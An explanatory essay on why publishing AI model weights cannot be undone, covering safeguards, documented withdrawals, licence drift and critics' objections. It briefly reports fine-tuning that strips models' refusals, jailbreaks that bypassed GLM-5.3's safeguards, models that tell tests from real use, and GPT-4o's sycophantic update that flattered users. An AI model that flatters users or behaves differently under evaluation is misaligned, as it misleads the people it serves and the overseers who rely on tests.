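# Publishing AI model weights as a decision that cannot be undone

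## What a developer gives up by publishing weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they are enough to run it. A company can keep its model's weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or a paid service, or it can post the weights online for anyone to download. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have all posted some. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A number of researchers conclude that a developer has to catch a dangerous model before publishing the weights, because it cannot dependably do so afterwards.

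According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two models the company published in August 2025 has about 117 billion weights but takes up only 61 gibibytes, which fits on a single high-end graphics chip. Training it took 2.1 million chip-hours, but anyone can copy it by downloading the file.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access to AI models, from models that nobody outside the company can use to releases that include the training data and code. The important distinction here is whether anyone can download the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, even if millions of people use the model through an app or an API (an interface through which other programs send the model requests). Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call open-weight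 models open source, although most developers don't release the training data and code.

Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, takes far less computing power and skill than training a new one, according to a 2024 report on open weights by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. People can use it to train the model in a language that the developer neglected, or to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. They can then publish the derivative model too.

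### Safeguards in the weights and in the service

Developers put safeguards in two places. They build some into the weights, by filtering hazardous material out of the training data or training the model to refuse certain requests. They put others in the service around the model, such as classifiers that block bad prompts and answers, checks on who the customer is, and staff who look through usage for signs of abuse. ChatGPT has both kinds, but someone who downloads gpt-oss gets only the safeguards in the weights, plus any they choose to add. OpenAI called its document on the gpt-oss models a model card rather than a "system card" because other people would be building the systems.

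Safeguards in the service are the easiest to lose. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains that a content filter is extra code attached to the program that runs the model, so anyone with the weights and some technical skill can write a program without it.

Removing a safeguard from the weights takes more work, though often not much. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* estimates that undoing current tamper-resistant fine-tuning takes minutes and dozens of training examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally. Giving a model a dangerous ability it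 never had is harder because it takes a suitable dataset, computing power and expertise, so the abilities a model originally learned matter more than what its developer later trained it to withhold.

### How a developer filters a closed model after launch

A developer that has not published a model's weights can still keep the model out of use after launch if it proves unsafe. It can also watch how people use the model and suspend those who abuse it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign whose accounts the company had banned. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators had used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents. Keeping the weights private also lets a developer patch a model's behaviour, go back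 to an earlier version, or retire the model.

OpenAI used several of these tools within a few days in April 2025, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 April the company began releasing an update of its model GPT-4o to ChatGPT users, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people, endorsing their doubts, feeding their anger and urging them towards impulsive acts. By 27 April early usage data and users' complaints had made the problem clear. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which removed much of the problem. On 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

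The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small trial group of users liked it, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the test and trial results were good, a decision it later called wrong. It suspected several causes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The checks before launch missed the problem, and OpenAI dealt with it about five days after the rollout began. That was quick, but *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and OpenAI acknowledged that many of them were asking it for deeply personal advice.

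GPT-4o is also an example of retirement, and OpenAI could take or reverse each step. It removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers when users protested (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to OpenAI (2026). Business customers kept limited access until 3 April, under the schedule in OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

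OpenAI can change or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't do this to downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues, who draw the same contrast, put the model's downloads from the sharing site Hugging Face at over 3 million a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but people who have the old one could keep using it. At release, the company warned that determined attackers might fine-tune the models for harm, and that it would be unable to add mitigations or revoke access.

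### The argument and its critics

Set out as premises, the case for filtering before publication runs as follows.

1. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall the copies.
2. Safeguards do not bind those who hold the weights.
3. So the developer cannot correct errors that come to light later.
4. So the developer's only reliable filter is the release decision, the choice whether, when and how to publish the weights.

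Premise 3 is strictly an inference from the two before it, and it needs some defence because developers regularly fix ordinary software even though nobody can recall the old copies. Users install security patches because the flaws endanger them, whereas a model that will help with a weapon endangers other people, and whoever wants that help will keep the old copy. Honest users may not update either. Tse and colleagues point out that a fix to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

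Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that every step before release matters more because release is irreversible. Tse and colleagues want developers to set the warning levels in their tests more cautiously for open-weight models than for closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that a developer that cannot release a model safely must not release it.

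Critics dispute different parts of the argument. Those who attack premise 1 accept that some copies will survive but deny that this makes much difference. GitHub, the code-hosting company, told NTIA that even public files are obscure by default and become widely available only through platforms, which can govern them. The UK AI Security Institute also thinks that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, though it accepts that nobody can reverse a release. A developer may give up even that much control, as Mistral AI did when it published Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Developers who have tried to withdraw published weights have not got the copies back.

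Researchers who build safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning are challenging premise 2. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues kept hazardous material out of the training data, so that fine-tuning would have little hidden knowledge to uncover. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part, says this can resist hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training. That is a serious result, and premise 2 is too strong as it stands. But O'Brien and Casper do not claim to have refuted it. In their later paper, they note that one attempt at such filtering on gpt-oss was ineffective, and that a person with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards. They hope to make doing so take more data and training.

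One objection to premise 3 is that the developer is not the only party able to correct a model. Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers can drop a bad version or put filters around it. NTIA observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which can be subject to legal demands. These measures help with ordinary customers but do little about an attacker who runs the model on his own machines.

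Premise 4 faces two kinds of objection. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a welfare model of release decisions, concludes with a portfolio of controls that includes monitoring on hosted services and investment in defence, so that the release decision is not the only safeguard. Other critics object to the word "reliable". David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", a remark that Zhang quotes. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. If these critics are right, the release decision is a poor filter too. But a developer that distrusts its own tests has more reason to hesitate over publishing, which it cannot undo, and to value keeping the choice open.

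Someone could also accept all four premises but dispute their importance. Most of those who wrote to NTIA wanted it to look at marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that from existing models and other tools. When the marginal risk is small, a filter's misses do little damage.

### What the second filter is worth

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model if it proves dangerous after release. If checks before release miss a share *p* of dangerous models, and the developer catches and withdraws a share *c* of those after launch, the share still in use is *p* × (1 − *c*). For example, if the checks miss 20% and monitoring leads to the withdrawal of 75% of those, 5% stay in use. Without withdrawal, all 20% stay in use, and the checks would have to miss only 5% to achieve the same result. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured either rate.

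| Of 100 dangerous models | Closed, checks miss 20% | Open-weight, checks miss 20% | Open-weight, checks miss 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before release | 80 | 80 | 95 |
| Caught after release | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Still in use | 5 | 20 | 5 |

The checks have to improve by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the share of missed models that monitoring catches. The factor is four in this example, but it would be two if monitoring caught half of the missed models and ten if it caught 90%. The improvement an open-weight developer needs therefore depends on how well closed developers monitor their models, and outsiders have little information about that.

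The calculation assumes that the two filters miss independently. Monitoring has to catch 75% of the faulty models that the tests missed, and these may be harder to catch. If both filters share a blind spot, so that monitoring catches only 40% of these models, 12% stay in use instead of 5%. Monitoring can also be especially good at catching what tests miss, as with GPT-4o, where ordinary users noticed at once a fault that the tests had never measured. But those users complained because they disliked the fault, whereas a person who gets help with a cyberattack does not complain, so the developer has to look for the misuse in the logs.

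A further assumption is that a model does no harm before the developer detects it. If each of the 15 models caught late instead does a fifth of the harm it would have done undetected, that adds the equivalent of 3 models, and the closed developer's score worsens from 5 to 8. For a harm that needs only one success, such as the release of a pathogen, late detection may not help at all. Both corrections reduce the advantage of keeping weights closed, and so does any filtering that still works after publication. If hosting companies and replacement versions took a quarter of the bad open-weight models out of use, the checks could miss 6.7% and still match the closed developer's 5%.

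### What a stricter filter costs

The table leaves out safe models. No test perfectly separates safe models from dangerous ones, so a developer that wants to miss 5 in 100 dangerous models instead of 20, using the same test, will have to withhold the weights of more safe models. Each safe model withheld is a loss, because open weights allow many uses that a closed service does not.

Tse and colleagues group the benefits of publishing weights into outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and the spread of power. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so most universities and countries need somebody else's model if they want to study or adapt one. Some research on how models work internally requires access to the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. A hospital or bank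 can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending records to the developer. Speakers of a language that companies have little commercial reason to support can fine-tune a model to serve them. Security teams can adapt one to look for vulnerabilities in their own systems without depending on a handful of suppliers.

Most of these benefits come from the same loss of control that worries the argument's supporters. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, subscribers who had grown attached to it had no say. A clinic that has built its record-keeping on gpt-oss-120b can keep running it as long as it has the hardware, whatever OpenAI decides.

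## What happens when a developer withdraws published weights

Since 2023, Meta has tried once and Microsoft three times to take back weights that had reached the public. Copies survived every time. The cases differ in what else survived and in how hard the model now is to get.

### Four attempts

From 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, only to researchers who asked for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, and users soon put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta filed takedown requests. CyberScoop reported that anyone could easily download the model through various torrents, and that someone had proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page. In June, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard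 Blumenthal complained to Mark Zuckerberg that the model was available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Hawley's office, 2023).

In April 2024, Microsoft withdrew the language model WizardLM-2 a few hours after its researchers in Beijing published it. Microsoft requires an internal Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, which summarises reporting by The Information. The team said it had "accidentally missed" the safety testing. Several people had downloaded the model before Microsoft withdrew it, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

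Microsoft's VibeVoice turns text into up to 90 minutes of speech in as many as four voices, and can copy a voice from a recording. The company published it on 25 August 2025. By 5 September it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the speech code, according to the log in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). In an earlier notice, which the GitHub user ivanrdg preserved in a copy of the project, Microsoft promised to keep the project disabled until it was confident that "out-of-scope use is no longer possible". The current notice omits that promise. Microsoft still links to a version with 1.5 billion weights but withdrew one with 7 billion. The Hugging Face user LeeAeron got the withdrawn version from ModelScope, another model-sharing site, and reposted it as *VibeVoice 7B*. AEmotion Studio has restored the speech code from a version that other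 developers had saved, and its software downloads the models from the studio's own mirror.

Microsoft released Mage-Flow, a family of models that generate and edit images, on 22 July 2026, according to *Mage*, the project's code page. It gave the models the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, and described them as for research only. One of the official model pages, *Mage-Flow-Base*, was still up on 28 July. The Hugging Face user M-vdBerg maintains an unmodified copy, called *Mage-Flow*, downloaded from the official page around 30 July, before the removal, so the models were available for about eight days or longer. *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, by the anonymous aggregator Daily News, reported that the official pages had begun returning errors. Neither M-vdBerg nor Daily News gives a reason, and the removal may have had nothing to do with safety. Microsoft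 took down the weights but left the code on GitHub, roughly the reverse of what it had done with VibeVoice's smaller version.

People noticed these four withdrawals because somebody wanted the models enough to keep copies. If a developer withdrew an obscure model before anyone had downloaded it, there would be no mirrors and probably no news reports, so nobody can estimate from these cases how often withdrawals succeed.

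### What stays behind

When people call a release irreversible, they may be thinking of the copies, the models others have derived from them, the know-how that has spread, or the harm already done.

Copies of all four models outlasted the official ones. M-vdBerg's copy is byte-identical to the download from Microsoft and comes with checksums for verifying it. But few people seem to use the copies for which Hugging Face gives a download count. LeeAeron's copy of VibeVoice had 64 downloads in a month, and a copy of Mage-Flow posted by the user OsGo had 7. These counts leave out other mirrors and torrents, and there are no matching figures from before the withdrawals, so they can't show how far use fell. They fit the idea that a withdrawal deters casual users, but a fraudster who wants to imitate a particular person's voice will still search for a copy.

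Derivative models are harder to track down than exact copies. A platform can find exact copies by comparing checksums, but anyone who compresses or converts the weights produces a file with a different checksum. Within days of Mage-Flow's release, Comfy-Org had repackaged it as *Mage-Flow*, a 58.8-gigabyte collection for the image-generation program ComfyUI. Another user made a compressed version, *Mage Flow NVFP4 AJH*. Daily News reported that several such conversions were still available after the official pages had gone. *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp* is a similar conversion of the withdrawn larger version of VibeVoice, and it needs about 13 gigabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card.

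Know-how spreads mainly through papers. Microsoft's technical report *Mage-Flow* (2026) explains how the team combined a small image encoder, a model that works at any image shape, and faster training software, and deleting the weights doesn't remove that explanation. ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, accepted the VibeVoice paper for an oral presentation. Companies also publish papers about closed models, though, and a reader who has only the paper needs data and computing power to rebuild the system. Having the weights makes it much easier to learn from a model, since anyone who has them can generate as many outputs as they like and train another model on those outputs. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counts models trained this way among the possible derivatives of an open-weight model. These models contain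 none of the original weights, and it is hard to see how a developer would withdraw them.

Withdrawing a model can't undo the harm it has already done. Microsoft removed VibeVoice's code because people had already misused it. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that Runway created with funding from Stability AI, had spread widely by the time its removal drew attention in 2024. In *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?*, IEEE Spectrum (2024) described the model as particularly implicated in producing child sexual abuse material and noted that popular platforms had been hosting it. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such material synthetically. A developer who withdraws a closed model can't undo past harm or recall its papers either, but can stop the model from doing new harm. A developer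 who has published the weights loses that ability because copies and derivatives survive.

### What can still hold back a withdrawn model

A single takedown can cover many copies on one hosting platform. In a letter to GitHub about LLaMA dated 20 March 2023, Meta alleged that all or most of the copies linked to a project infringed its rights as much as the project itself. GitHub (2023) reported applying the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. The notice had no effect on the torrents, which have no central host to notify.

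A takedown also needs a legal ground or a willing platform. Meta could complain about copying because its licence did not let researchers pass the weights on to the public. But Microsoft had published VibeVoice and Mage-Flow under the MIT licence, which permits redistribution. LeeAeron makes this argument on the page for the VibeVoice copy and invites any rights holder who disagrees to file a copyright complaint with Hugging Face. M-vdBerg offers to delete the Mage-Flow mirror if a rights holder asks. A developer that picks a permissive licence gives up most of its power to demand a takedown before it knows whether it will need one, though a platform may still remove a model under its own rules.

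Some licences allow copying but forbid particular uses, such as surveillance or malware. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found permissive licences on 61.4% of 500 leading models and custom licences with use policies on 17.8%. Google's Gemma models, another 3.4%, have a separate use policy. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that licences with use policies have been gaining on fully open ones, measured by downloads. Developers are therefore keeping more control on paper, but modified versions of their models often omit the licence terms.

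For *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected the records of 2.14 million public models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and extracted just over a million links between parent models and their derivatives. They traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models whose licences restricted use on ethical grounds, up to ten steps away. A step might be fine-tuning, compressing the model or merging it with another. At each step they checked whether the public licence information still showed a restriction. The share of models showing one halved every 1.31 steps. The fitted curve puts that share at about 59% one step from the original, 35% at two steps and 20% at three.

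Xu and colleagues also asked how often an outsider could work out from public records which terms apply to a model, which requires usable information about its ancestors as well as the model itself. This was possible for 38% of models one step away from an original and 9% of those seven steps away. They call the seven-step mark the "governance horizon", the point past which an outsider can't tell which terms apply to at least 80% of models. The missing information at the first step probably matters more, because *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that only 7% of downloads go to models two or more rounds of modification away from an original.

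Xu and colleagues blame the way people record licence terms. A derivative inherits a model's abilities through the weights, but it keeps the licence only if its developer writes the terms down again. For comparison, they looked at Python packages, which list their dependencies in machine-readable form. They started with packages under the GPL, a licence that requires derivatives to keep its terms. An index of licence restrictiveness fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then roughly levelled off instead of heading towards zero. The comparison is loose, because the two studies score different things, and software also lost nearly half its restrictiveness at the first step.

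Better record-keeping would help somewhat. Xu and colleagues simulated a platform rule that copies an ancestor's terms onto any derivative without a stated licence. When the platform enforced the rule in fewer than half of cases, the horizon did not move, partly because many model families have no ancestor with clear terms to copy. They also simulated a rule that required every model to declare its terms and treated it as restricted if no ancestor's terms were available. At 75% enforcement, this rule extended the horizon to about 20 steps on average, although the range was wide.

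Licence terms also disappear when programmers build a model into an application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced models from Hugging Face into 140,000 software projects and found that 35.5% of the steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), licences written specially for AI survived only 4.2% of such steps.

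Some modifiers do pass the terms on. Video Rebirth, which makes an add-on to speed up the video model MiniMax-H3, repeats the original licence on its page, *hyperflow*, and warns users that the licence does not cover the EU, the UK, South Korea or the US without separate permission. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge, as a limit on their results, that a restriction may remain legally binding after its label has gone. But a developer must find a user before it can enforce the licence, and criminals will ignore the licence even if they see it.

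Cloud and inference providers, which run models on their own machines for paying customers, can refuse to run a withdrawn model. Hugging Face lists no inference provider for M-vdBerg's copy of Mage-Flow or for the converted VibeVoice, though this could reflect weak demand as easily as refusal. But in November 2026, ComfyUI's documentation page, *Mage-Flow*, still offered the repackaged weights and a link to run the model on ComfyUI's own cloud service.

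Refusal wouldn't stop people from running these two models. Mage-Flow needs 18 to 20 gigabytes of memory, which a good home graphics card has. Refusal would be a bigger obstacle for models so large that most people have to rent hardware to run them, and those may also be the most dangerous models. That obstacle shrinks as people compress models and buy better chips, and even gpt-oss-120b already fits on one high-end chip.

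Export controls can quickly shut down a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for all customers worldwide. Khawam (2026) recounts this in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* and argues that such controls can still help with open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The June order worked because one company ran the models. An order to stop exporting published weights achieves nothing once people abroad have copies. A government has to act on the developer before release, or on the suppliers of chips and computing power afterwards.

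A developer can also try to draw users away with a better model. In December 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller system that starts speaking in about 300 milliseconds. To reduce the risk of deepfakes, Microsoft supplied the voices in an embedded format and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to contact the team. The new model may suit someone who wants a quick narrator, but someone who wants to imitate another person has every reason to keep using the old one. Whenever a developer makes a successor safer by removing an ability, the people it most needs to win over will tend to stay with the old version, because they want that ability.

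It is also hard to tell how fast people abandon an old open-weight model. OpenAI could count the people who still chose GPT-4o because every request passed through its servers. Hugging Face can count downloads, but someone who downloaded VibeVoice in August 2025 can use it for years without appearing in any later count.

### Who chooses among published models

A developer can withdraw published weights but can't control which models other people go on using. Users decide what to download, modifiers decide what to build on, and hosts decide what to offer. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied the results of these choices across about two million models on Hugging Face, grouping them into family trees that link each modified model to its parent. They found that licences within these trees drift towards more permissive terms, a finding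 that Xu and colleagues cite and extend. This drift can happen without anyone planning it, because developers who would rather not deal with restrictions can leave them out, and the next person inherits the simpler terms.

When someone merges several models, the result may also end up with a permissive licence even though at least one parent had a restrictive one. Xu and colleagues found that this happened in 6.6% of merges where the parents' terms conflicted, compared with 4.5% where all the parents were restrictive. The difference is small but in the same direction as in the family trees, and they warn that differences in the models' ages might explain part of it.

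Most people who modify the weights seem to care mainly about speed, memory and quality. The notes to *Mage Flow NVFP4 AJH* describe tests for fuzzy hair and skin in the pictures. Video Rebirth made its add-on to let MiniMax-H3 produce a video in eight steps. M-vdBerg says that hosting the Mage-Flow mirror involves no safety review. None of this is sinister, but none of these people has taken over the job of deciding whether the model should be in circulation. With VibeVoice, other developers restored the code that Microsoft had removed because of misuse.

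Selection can favour safety in some respects. A business that wants a customer service chatbot will avoid a model that insults customers, and a host that cares about its reputation may refuse to list a model people use for abuse. These choices mostly protect the businesses and hosts themselves. People have fine-tuned thousands of text models to drop their safeguards because a different group of users wanted such models, and the businesses' preferences do not remove them.

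When most users prefer the safer model, the dangerous one becomes less popular but stays available. This can reduce harm that grows with the number of users, such as harm from spam or sycophantic advice. It helps much less when one capable person is enough to cause the harm, because that person can still download a model that gets only seven downloads a month.

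## Objections to the claim that release is irreversible

Most critics of the claim that release is irreversible accept that copies of published weights remain after the weights are withdrawn. They question how much those copies matter.

### Having the weights and running them

Someone who downloads a large model still needs machines with enough memory to hold it, software to run it and the skill to get useful results. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (April 2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, roughly estimated what the machines would cost. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could break into software largely on its own, and commentators feared an open-weight equivalent. Lambert estimated that serving a model with 8 trillion weights, about eight times as many as the largest open-weight models then had,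 would take something like 100 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) and cost about $10,000 a day, and that it might still run very slowly.

Lambert asked readers not to treat these numbers as ground truth, but the arithmetic is plausible. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 8 terabytes, which would fill 100 chips with 80 gigabytes each and leave no room for working memory. The price comes to about $4 an hour per chip. He added that a model like Mythos also depends on a harness, the software that gives it tools and lets it act, and Anthropic had told outsiders nothing about the one it used. Far fewer people could therefore run such a model than could download it. Lambert concluded that publishing would give the best attackers better tools but wouldn't be "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

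In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between making a model available and making it accessible. They divide access into resourcing (whether people can afford to host and run the model), technical usability (whether they have the interfaces and skills to operate it) and utility (whether it does what they need, for instance in their own language). They calculated that running a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight H100s, which cost about $200,000. The uncompressed version needs 11, or 12 for the longest inputs, at about $300,000. DeepSeek v3 needs eight of a newer chip, at $256,000. They note that such prices shut out universities but can also discourage criminals.

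However, these barriers fall quickly. Solaiman and colleagues found that distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1, which are smaller models trained to imitate it, could run on one chip, and that the smallest would run on a personal computer. Lambert's estimate also assumed that an open-weight equivalent of Mythos would be about as big as Mythos. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3. An Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that it too could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Z.ai had not needed a larger model to achieve this. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's statement that GLM-5.3 started from the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from its main body of data.

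The research organisation Epoch AI then found that $1,000 of computing power was enough to attack Firefox with GLM-5.3 (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The researchers told the model which version of the browser to target and let it read the changes that Firefox's developers had since made to the public code. GLM-5.3 worked out which changes were security fixes, reconstructed the flaws behind them, and chained several together to escape the browser's protective sandbox. The resulting web page could have stolen files from anyone who visited it. According to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian report on the tests, the attack worked on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October and took the model 12 to 48 hours each time. A similar attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

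The Chrome result shows that cost still matters for harder targets, but a petty criminal could easily afford the Firefox attack. Even Lambert's figure of $10,000 a day is a barrier mainly to amateurs, since a gang that expects to extort millions can pay it for a week.

People can also avoid buying hardware by paying a company to run the model for them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day by August 2026. That was twice the volume OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. In early 2025 DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million output tokens for a model that took $256,000 of chips to run at home.

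An attacker who uses a host gives up some secrecy, though, because the host can look at the traffic and close the account. The cost objection is strongest here, because access to a very large model can be cheap or private but is harder to get both ways. Governments have noticed that they can restrict access through hosts. According to the national security site Lawfare, in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration was considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. But an attacker can still rent bare machines and run the weights himself, and the company that owns the machines sees much less of what he does.

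Lambert returned on 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, to his claim of a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He largely stood by it, but admitted that he was nervous about it and should have said more exactly what "fine" meant. He also pointed out that the Firefox exploit is only one step in an attack, since the attacker still has to get victims to visit the page. He is right, and this is why a cheap exploit doesn't lead directly to harm. But it is a weaker defence than the one he began with in April, because luring people to a web page doesn't require a data centre.

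### Whether old models stop mattering

One objection is that published weights stop causing harm once users abandon them for better models. This objection is strongest in cybersecurity, where an attack works only on flaws that nobody has fixed. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos, and Fasano and colleagues say these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, adds that defenders far outnumber attackers, own far more chips, and can check software with AI before they ship it. If defenders continue this work, a model that was formidable in 2026 may find very few flaws in software that a 2028 model has already checked.

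Defence doesn't catch up this way in every field. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, argues that some abilities, above all biological ones, will be as deadly in 2035 as they are today. A model that can explain how to make a dangerous virus doesn't get worse at it when a better model appears. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, its chief executive Dario Amodei worried that sufficiently capable models might let people quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years at best, as making and distributing Covid vaccines did. He thought testing should settle whether this worry is justified. If he is right, a model could still be dangerous long after it is obsolete as a product.

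Even in cybersecurity, old models may stay useful to attackers for longer than this objection implies. Some systems never get updates and the rest get them late. The Firefox attack exploited the delay between a developer publishing a fix and users receiving it. Each new fix gives attackers clues about the flaw it repairs, so a model that can read fixes doesn't need to find undiscovered flaws. Such a model stays useful as long as software developers publish fixes before shipping them. Epoch's researchers want those developers to shorten the delay, which would remove much of GLM-5.3's value to attackers, but an AI developer deciding whether to publish weights can't control whether that happens.

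A published model's abilities can also grow after release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and within two months further training of the same base had produced a model with abilities close to those of Mythos. An evaluation of GLM-5.2 in June would therefore have been a poor guide to what a capable group could make of it by August. Few outsiders have Z.ai's data, staff or computing power, so others with GLM-5.2 might not have been able to do the same. A better harness can also improve what a model can do without any change to the weights.

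Safeguards become less effective as a model ages. Mcmurchie expects that someone in 2035 will find it trivial to get round the protections on today's best models, because attacks improve while the old model's defences stay fixed. The same problem would apply to any safeguards that developers manage to build into the weights. A safeguard that resists the fine-tuning methods of 2026 is worth having, but the published copy will also have to resist later methods, with no updates. A developer can retire a closed model before its defences become hopeless.

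### Closed models escape too

Keeping weights private doesn't guarantee control over them. Meta gave LLaMA only to researchers, but someone still posted it on 4chan. Thieves could also steal weights from a developer's servers. Even without the weights, a rival can copy much of what a closed model does by paying for access and training another model on its answers, a practice called distillation. In July 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and many others signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter supporting open-weight models. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that it defended distillation as a widely used way of building on existing technology.

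Amodei holds that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, notes that some people doubt the recent accusations of distillation, on grounds of timing and technical effectiveness, while others find evidence for them. Dangerous abilities have been spreading, whatever the mechanism. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a June warning from the Five Eyes, the cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as an admission that nobody can now restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning people. The critic therefore questions what one developer achieves by guarding one set of weights if these abilities will be public within months anyway.

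Artzi, who is broadly sympathetic to open models, grants that safeguards can fail but thinks a pistol is still safer locked away than lying on a table. Suppose, for illustration, that a closed model's weights have a 20% chance of getting out while they are still dangerous. Publishing them raises that to 100%, a fivefold increase, though still a difference of degree, as the critics say. The chance of a leak could be much higher than 20% for a developer with poor security. Theft also usually puts the weights in fewer hands. A state that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, whereas publishing gives it to that state and everyone else. LLaMA is the exception, since whoever leaked it wanted everyone to have it.

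With distillation, the copier gets the abilities late and has to pay for the training. Amodei doesn't think distillation can produce a model equal to the best American ones. Distillation on an industrial scale also involves enormous numbers of requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can look for suspicious accounts and close them.

Withholding a model's weights can be useful even if it only delays the spread of an ability. Fasano and colleagues say that withholding Mythos gave defenders a head start before GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later. In their tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never bypassed those on the protected Claude models. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in this conclusion. The claim about the head start is easier to accept because defenders found many vulnerabilities before the public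 had a comparable model.

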